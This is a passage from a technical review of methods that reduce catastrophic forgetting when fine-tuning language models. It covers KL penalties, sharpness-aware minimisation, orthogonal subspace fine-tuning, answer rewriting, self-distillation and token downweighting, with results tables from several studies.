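| Models | Qwen 2.5 chat, 1.5 to 14 billion | three chat models, 3 to 4 billion |
| Trained weights | LoRA adapter, rank 32 | all |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Data | 1,000 examples each of five text tasks | 9,600 questions and answers on new facts |
| Penalty | $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$ |
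| Penalised tokens | not specified | answers only |

Which tokens the penalty covers could matter most. Riemer and colleagues' prompts include whole news articles and other long passages. If the penalty covered the prompts, it would have kept the model close to its initial predictions on a lot of ordinary text, which is similar to replay. Shi and colleagues' penalty covered only short factual answers.

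The direction of the divergence is probably not the whole explanation. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) added a penalty in the same direction as Riemer and colleagues' to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, mainly of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A weak penalty failed to prevent forgetting, and a strong one suppressed learning without preserving the old abilities. Their runs updated all the weights, so the use of LoRA is another possible explanation. No experiment has yet varied the direction, the penalised tokens, the data and the use of LoRA one at a time. Repeating Riemer and colleagues' runs with the penalty restricted to answer tokens would be a good start.

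### Sharpness-aware training

A penalty limits how far a model moves. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, instead looks for weights around which the loss is flat. Li and colleagues applied it to forgetting. SAM minimises the worst loss $f$ within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights $w$:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} f(w+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla f(w)}{\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert}$$

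At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first computes the gradient and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. If two sets of weights both have a loss of 0.30, but the worst nearby loss is 0.80 for one and 0.35 for the other, SAM favours the second.

A comparison of three Llama-2-7B models motivated Li and colleagues' work. The more a model had forgotten, the sharper its loss surface was. As MMLU scores fell from 40.5% to 33.5% to 23.3%, the average of three sharpness measures rose from 74.6 to 76.1 to 78.5. Three models are too few to establish a link, and the comparison can't show whether sharpness caused forgetting or the reverse.

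Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B first on Alpaca's general instructions, then on a second dataset. The model averaged 51.9% on general tests before the second stage.

| Second dataset | After ordinary training (%) | After SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, chat conversations | 45.8 | 51.6 |
| Open-Platypus, reasoning questions | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| MetaMathQA, mathematics | 45.1 | 48.9 |

SAM recovered least on mathematics, the narrowest of the three. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained on Open-Platypus, fell from 61.5% to 52.2% with ordinary training and scored 62.0% with SAM. A 1.1-billion-parameter model showed no forgetting with either method.

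These figures probably overstate SAM's benefit. Each SAM step computes two gradients, so Li and colleagues gave the ordinary runs two passes through the data and the SAM runs one, to equalise the computation. The SAM runs therefore made half as many weight updates. The table also contains only general scores, so the SAM models may have forgotten less because they learned less. It is also unclear why SAM should protect old abilities, since it flattens the loss only on the new data.

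### Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning

Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT), proposed by Nayak and colleagues, restricts the direction of change instead of penalising change. If the initial model is near a low point of the old loss, a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights raises that loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$, where $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A safe update therefore avoids the directions in which the loss curves most. But for 7 billion weights $H$ has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so OSFT instead uses singular value decomposition to break each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, and assumes that the pieces with the largest singular values hold the important knowledge.

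Before training, OSFT marks the strongest directions of each matrix as protected. A layer whose outputs resemble its inputs gets more protection, on the theory that such layers pass information along and changes there do more harm. During training, the method removes part of each gradient $G$:

$$G' = G - U U^{\top} G\, V V^{\top}$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the protected output and input directions. All the weights can still change, and the model doesn't grow.

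Measuring that resemblance requires samples from the previous task. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) points out that these samples are unavailable before the first fine-tuning run, which is where someone with a downloaded model usually starts. In July 2026, Red Hat, the software company that maintains an OSFT implementation, recommended a simple setting that protects about 70% of the model and leaves 30% free to change.

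Nayak and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on eight tasks in a row, including code, arithmetic and multilingual text. Average accuracy was 48.4% with OSFT, 23.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 52.3% when the model was trained on all eight tasks together. When answers were compared with the initial model's for helpfulness, the OSFT model lost 20% of the comparisons and the model with ordinary fine-tuning lost 53%.

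The average score on six tests of general ability fell only from 47.2% to 46.6%, but school mathematics dropped from 26.1% to 7.7%, offset by gains in multilingual question answering and three other tests. Red Hat compares OSFT to writing on the blank part of a whiteboard and leaving everything else untouched, but these results don't support that comparison. Red Hat also claims that a lower learning rate can't solve the problem, which conflicts with the results of Joshi and colleagues and of Prashant and colleagues.

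Chavan and colleagues identify two leaks in OSFT. The first is in the formula, which removes only the part of the gradient that is protected on both the input and the output side. Take a matrix with one strong and one weak direction, and a gradient for it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

If OSFT protects the strong direction, it changes only the 1 in $G$ to 0. After a step with a learning rate of 0.1, the output for the input (1, 0) changes from (5, 0) to (5, −0.3). Keeping the response to that input unchanged also requires setting the 3 to 0, and setting the 2 to 0 stops other inputs from adding anything to the protected output.

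The Adam optimizer is a second source of change in protected directions. It rescales each weight's gradient separately, so even a projected gradient can produce an update that points partly in those directions. Chavan and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight examples for 60 steps. Even when they removed all of the gradient that lay in protected directions, 69% of the final change in the weights was in those directions.

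The paper's own method, Subspace Tuning, projects the update after Adam has computed it and protects 99% of the directions. In the small experiment, it raised the loss on unrelated sentences by 0.13, compared with 0.72 for projecting the gradient and 13.0 for training with no restriction. When Qwen3-8B was trained on science, finance, pathology and medicine, the strictest version of Subspace Tuning lost about one point of general ability on average. OSFT lost between 18 and 26 points, though it still forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning.

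Such strict protection can limit learning, so Subspace Tuning can recompute the protected directions during training. Doing this every ten steps raised new-task scores to the level of ordinary fine-tuning but lowered general ability by another 3 to 5 points. Chavan and colleagues also trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers without any reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning sharply shortened its replies, while Subspace Tuning kept them close to their original length. The comparison with OSFT used OSFT's published settings, and Chavan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tuned the learning rate separately for restricted and unrestricted training, so better settings for the competing methods could close part of the gap.

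## Does changing the training answers prevent forgetting?

Some methods change the training answers, or how much each part of an answer counts, instead of counteracting the answers by adding replay or a penalty to the loss. They are based on the idea that a model has to change a lot to produce answers it assigns a low probability, and that these changes cause much of the forgetting. In one controlled comparison, having the initial model rewrite the answers more than halved forgetting, but the fine-tuned model also learned about a sixth less. In another comparison, ignoring the unlikely words protected general ability better, but the model learned almost no new facts.

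### Unlikely answers and forgetting

Training raises a correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it, so training on unlikely tokens changes the model most.

Suppose the question is where an author was born, and the training answer is the single word "Santiago". Before fine-tuning, the model can't give the birthplace and would normally reply in a full sentence. Training on this answer teaches it the fact, but also to skip the sentence and stop after one word. If the answer is "The author was born in Santiago." instead, the model already assigns high probability to nearly every token. Only the name is new, so the model can learn the fact without learning a new way of answering.

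Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea by mixing original answers with the initial model's rewrites of them. As the share of rewritten answers grew, the weights moved less, the fine-tuned model's replies stayed closer to the initial model's, and its scores on mathematics, safety and helpfulness improved. This fits the explanation, though rewriting changes an answer's length, style and content together.

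In the extreme case, the model writes all of its own training answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-1B in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They took 14,624 questions from each of two general instruction datasets and trained the model on either the datasets' harmless answers or answers it had written itself. They then counted how many of 440 harmful requests it fulfilled. Training on the datasets' answers greatly increased that number. Training on its own answers increased it far less, and on one dataset the model was slightly safer after the first of five epochs than before training.

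Both runs used the same LoRA set-up, so the damage came from the content or format of the new answers. But a model trained on its own answers has little to learn, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a new task and stay safe. Fraser and colleagues also describe the model as instruction-tuned but link to Meta's base version, which would have had fewer refusals to lose.

### Rewriting the correct answers

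Yang and colleagues propose giving the initial model each training question with its correct answer and prompting it to write its own answer, using the correct one as a guide. The new answers then go through a simple check for errors. In mathematics, for example, a program compares the final result of the new answer with that of the original, and if they differ, the original answer stays in the dataset. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual on the resulting dataset.

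The experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA. To measure helpfulness, GPT-4 judged whether the model's replies to 805 general instructions were better than those from an older OpenAI model. Before fine-tuning, the model won 66.0% of these comparisons. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training data | New task, initial model | New task, original answers | New task, rewritten answers | Helpfulness, original answers | Helpfulness, rewritten answers |
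|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| School mathematics | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Programming | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 76.5 | 76.1 |

Rewriting the training answers completely preserved helpfulness in the two cases where ordinary fine-tuning had damaged it, and the model learned about as much as it did from the original ones. The small differences in learning mean little, since the programming scores of 18.9% and 18.3% differ by one problem out of 164. Full fine-tuning on school mathematics gave a similar result, with helpfulness at 23.0% for the original answers and 61.2% for the rewritten ones.

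Rewriting the answers protected other abilities less. After training on programming, the model's score on function calls fell from 19.6% to 3.6% with the original answers and to 8.0% with the rewritten ones. Training on school mathematics also made the model less resistant to prompts designed to get around its refusals. It responded safely to 88.9% of these prompts before training, 54.8% after training on the original answers, and 65.6% after training on the rewritten ones.

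Shi and colleagues tested rewriting the training answers in six settings. Acquisition averaged 12.7 points and forgetting 11.5, compared with 15.2 and 28.1 for standard training. The benefit varied widely. Qwen3-4B forgot only 3.7 points on the engineering data, but SmolLM3 still forgot 27.2 on the biomedical data.

Rewriting can also add the initial model's errors to the training data, which these averages don't show. In the engineering domain, the judges confirmed the core facts in 246 answers from models trained on rewritten text and in 254 from models trained on the original text. But 149 of the 246 also contained a significant claim that the source didn't support, compared with 66 of the 254. The initial models already made such claims in 82 of their 121 confirmed answers. Training on short, sourced answers mostly removed this problem, while training on rewritten answers kept it. A check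 on the final result, like the one for mathematics, wouldn't catch these added claims.

RAFT, an earlier method from the same group, adds more checks. The initial model rewrites each answer, a program discards versions that differ too much in meaning from the original, and a 27-billion-parameter model merges the rest with the correct answers. Three judge models score the results. During training, the model also writes up to 64 tokens for each question, and a KL term pulls its probabilities towards those the initial model gives when the correct answer is in the prompt.

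In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, models trained with RAFT learned the most, gaining 16.2 points, but lost 14.0 to forgetting. RAFT's advantage in learning may be partly artificial, because the judges that scored its training answers came from the same model families as those that graded the final tests. Models trained with RAFT also forgot more on average than those trained with plain rewriting, and both forgot far more than those trained with InstructReplay, which lost 2.4 points. On the biomedical data, RAFT took at least 4.8 GPU-hours per model, more than twice as long as the longest InstructReplay run.

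### Training on the model's own outputs

Rewritten answers are fixed before training starts, so by the end of the run the model is learning from text that an earlier version of itself wrote. On-policy training instead uses text that the current model writes during the run. Reinforcement learning works this way, rewarding or penalising the model's own attempts, but it needs a way to score them.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replace the score with the correct answers that fine-tuning datasets already contain. The model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the question and writes a reply. As the teacher, it also sees the correct answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. For each token of the student's reply $y$ to a question $x$, training reduces the gap between their next-token probabilities:

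$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\;\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)\right]$$

where $c$ is the correct answer, $p_\theta$ the student and $p_T$ the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. Their theory uses the opposite direction of the divergence, but this one worked better in practice.

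Suppose the student is about to write an earthquake's location and gives the right name a probability of 0.001. The teacher has seen the answer and gives it 0.95, so training raises the student's probability sharply. At most other positions the two largely agree, so the loss is close to zero. The student can learn the name without writing it, because the loss compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, not only the one the student wrote.

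Shenfeld and colleagues expect less forgetting because two earlier studies, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, found that a model keeps more of its general ability the closer its output probabilities stay to the initial ones. A model's own replies are by definition fairly likely under its own probabilities. To test whether the teacher stays close to the initial model, they gave Qwen 2.5 7B the correct answers to tool-use questions. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 100%, and its KL divergence from the initial model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning. The 0.68 applies only to the teacher, and the trained student could end up closer to the initial model or farther from it.

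To test how well the model learned new facts, they taught the same 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters of 2025. It answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

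Training on the model's own replies, called self-distillation, also mostly preserved the length of its answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think wrote an average of 4,612 tokens per answer before it was trained on medical answers without reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 3,273 tokens and lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, the average was 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

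Shenfeld and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared on tool use, chemistry and medical questions, only self-distillation improved the new task without a significant drop on six general tests. They chose the ordinary fine-tuning runs by new-task score alone, which favours heavy training. Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on tool use at a carefully chosen learning rate, and it lost only 1.5 points on general tests. Self-distillation's advantage in retention might therefore be much smaller when compared with gentler fine-tuning.

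Self-distillation also did less well on smaller models. Shi and colleagues found that it learned 8.5 points and forgot 14.2 on average, worse than rewriting on both measures. The results of Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a small model makes less use of an answer in its prompt, so it is a weaker teacher. On chemistry questions, self-distillation learned less than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but four points more with 7 billion parameters and seven points more with 14 billion. Another possible reason is that a teacher that has just read a 30-token answer may also reply briefly, and the student then learns to do the same.

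The student can also copy other habits. Some trained models opened replies with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss removed these phrases. The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Because it keeps a model close to its old behaviour, it is poorly suited to replacing that behaviour, and Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty using it to turn an ordinary chat model into one that reasons step by step.

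### Ignoring the unlikely tokens

It is cheaper to keep the original answers and reduce the influence of their unlikely parts. Prashant and colleagues tested four methods of this kind alongside their FINCH schedule:

- STM leaves a token out of the loss if the token's own loss is above a threshold.
- DFT multiplies each token's loss by its probability $p$.
- TALR multiplies it by $p^{1/\tau}$, where the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly unlikely tokens lose weight.
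- FLOW gives less weight to whole examples with a high loss.

Each cell in the table gives the score on the new task, followed in brackets by the average change on four general tests. For Galician, the first number shows how the language of the replies compares with the initial model's, where 50 means equal.

| Method | Authors, Qwen3-4B | Authors, Llama-3-8B | Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | Galician, Qwen3-4B | Galician, Llama-3-8B |
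|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5 | 52.8 | 29.2 | 38.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Standard | 83.5 (−9.6) | 83.3 (−9.0) | 62.5 (−10.9) | 55.8 (−9.6) | 89.0 (−14.3) | 97.0 (−8.5) |
| STM | 53.8 (+0.6) | 50.8 (−3.4) | 49.2 (+0.4) | 55.0 (−0.8) | 81.5 (−1.0) | 95.0 (−4.0) |
| TALR | 62.5 (−2.5) | 63.3 (−4.8) | 48.3 (+0.1) | 54.2 (−5.1) | 77.5 (−0.9) | 93.0 (−3.8) |
| DFT | 55.8 (−1.1) | 58.8 (−4.2) | 46.7 (−2.0) | 49.2 (−9.7) | 80.0 (+2.4) | 93.5 (−8.6) |
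| FLOW | 77.5 (−8.0) | 76.0 (−12.2) | 58.3 (−6.6) | 50.8 (−10.2) | 90.0 (−12.3) | 94.5 (−17.8) |

STM protected general ability best but taught Qwen3-4B almost nothing about the invented authors, because it excludes unlikely tokens from the training targets and new facts consist of such tokens. The loss threshold was 2.5, which excludes any token with a probability below about 0.08. In the answer "The author's father was a florist", the model can predict every word except "florist", which might have a probability of 0.002 and therefore a loss of 6.2. So STM trains the model on the words around the fact but not on the fact itself.

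DFT weakens the training signal without removing it. Its effect on a token's score is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.002 for "florist". Xie and colleagues show that DFT is equivalent to ordinary training with a target of $2p - p^2$ for the correct token instead of 1. For "florist", the target is about 0.004, so training barely changes the token's score.

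Prashant and colleagues found that raising the STM threshold let the model learn more, but it then forgot roughly as much as with standard training. The tokens that carried the facts there also caused the forgetting. Unlikely tokens don't have to cause forgetting, though. FINCH kept all of them in the loss and taught Qwen3-4B about the authors with no average drop in its scores on the general tests.

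FLOW works on whole examples, so the facts still count toward the training loss, and the models learned most of them. But in all three Llama runs, the models forgot more with FLOW than with standard training.

Downweighting can also fail both to teach new facts and to prevent forgetting. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, DFT learned only 2.9 points and forgot 30.6, slightly more than standard training did. The end token may explain this. If the initial model would stop after one sentence with a probability of 0.3, and a new fact has a probability of 0.001, DFT gives the end token 300 times as much weight as the fact. The model can then learn to write short answers without learning the facts in them. In line with this, 908 of the DFT models' 1,620 answers on BIG-Bench Hard were unreadable, compared with 721 after standard training.

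### When the model already knows the material

These methods work better when the model already has most of the knowledge and the training answers mainly show it a different way to write. On chemistry, STM brought Llama-3-8B to 55.0%, less than a point below standard training, and reduced forgetting from 9.6 points to 0.8. In Galician, STM also came close to standard training, with less than half the forgetting.

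Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where a problem has many valid solutions and a token can be unlikely simply because the model would have phrased the step differently. They trained base models on worked solutions, with and without weighting each token's loss by its probability. Training with weighting did better in five of six mathematics runs. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy rose from 14.9% to 32.9% with weighting and to 16.7% without it.

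On medical reasoning, three of four models scored higher with weighting than with standard training, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 38.6% with weighting, compared with 47.4% without it. These scores measure how well the models learned the new subject, so they don't show whether weighting preserved their other abilities.

Xie and colleagues point out that a low probability can mean either that the training answer is one of many good ones or that the model lacks the knowledge it is supposed to learn. Weighting by probability treats both cases alike. Their method gives the remaining weight to a target based partly on a second model's probabilities, so an unlikely token still contributes to training. The method had the highest average score in all ten of their runs. The second model was usually the instruction-tuned version of the one being trained. It can help with reasoning that it already does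 well, but it couldn't supply a fact that is new to both models, such as the occupation of an invented author's father.
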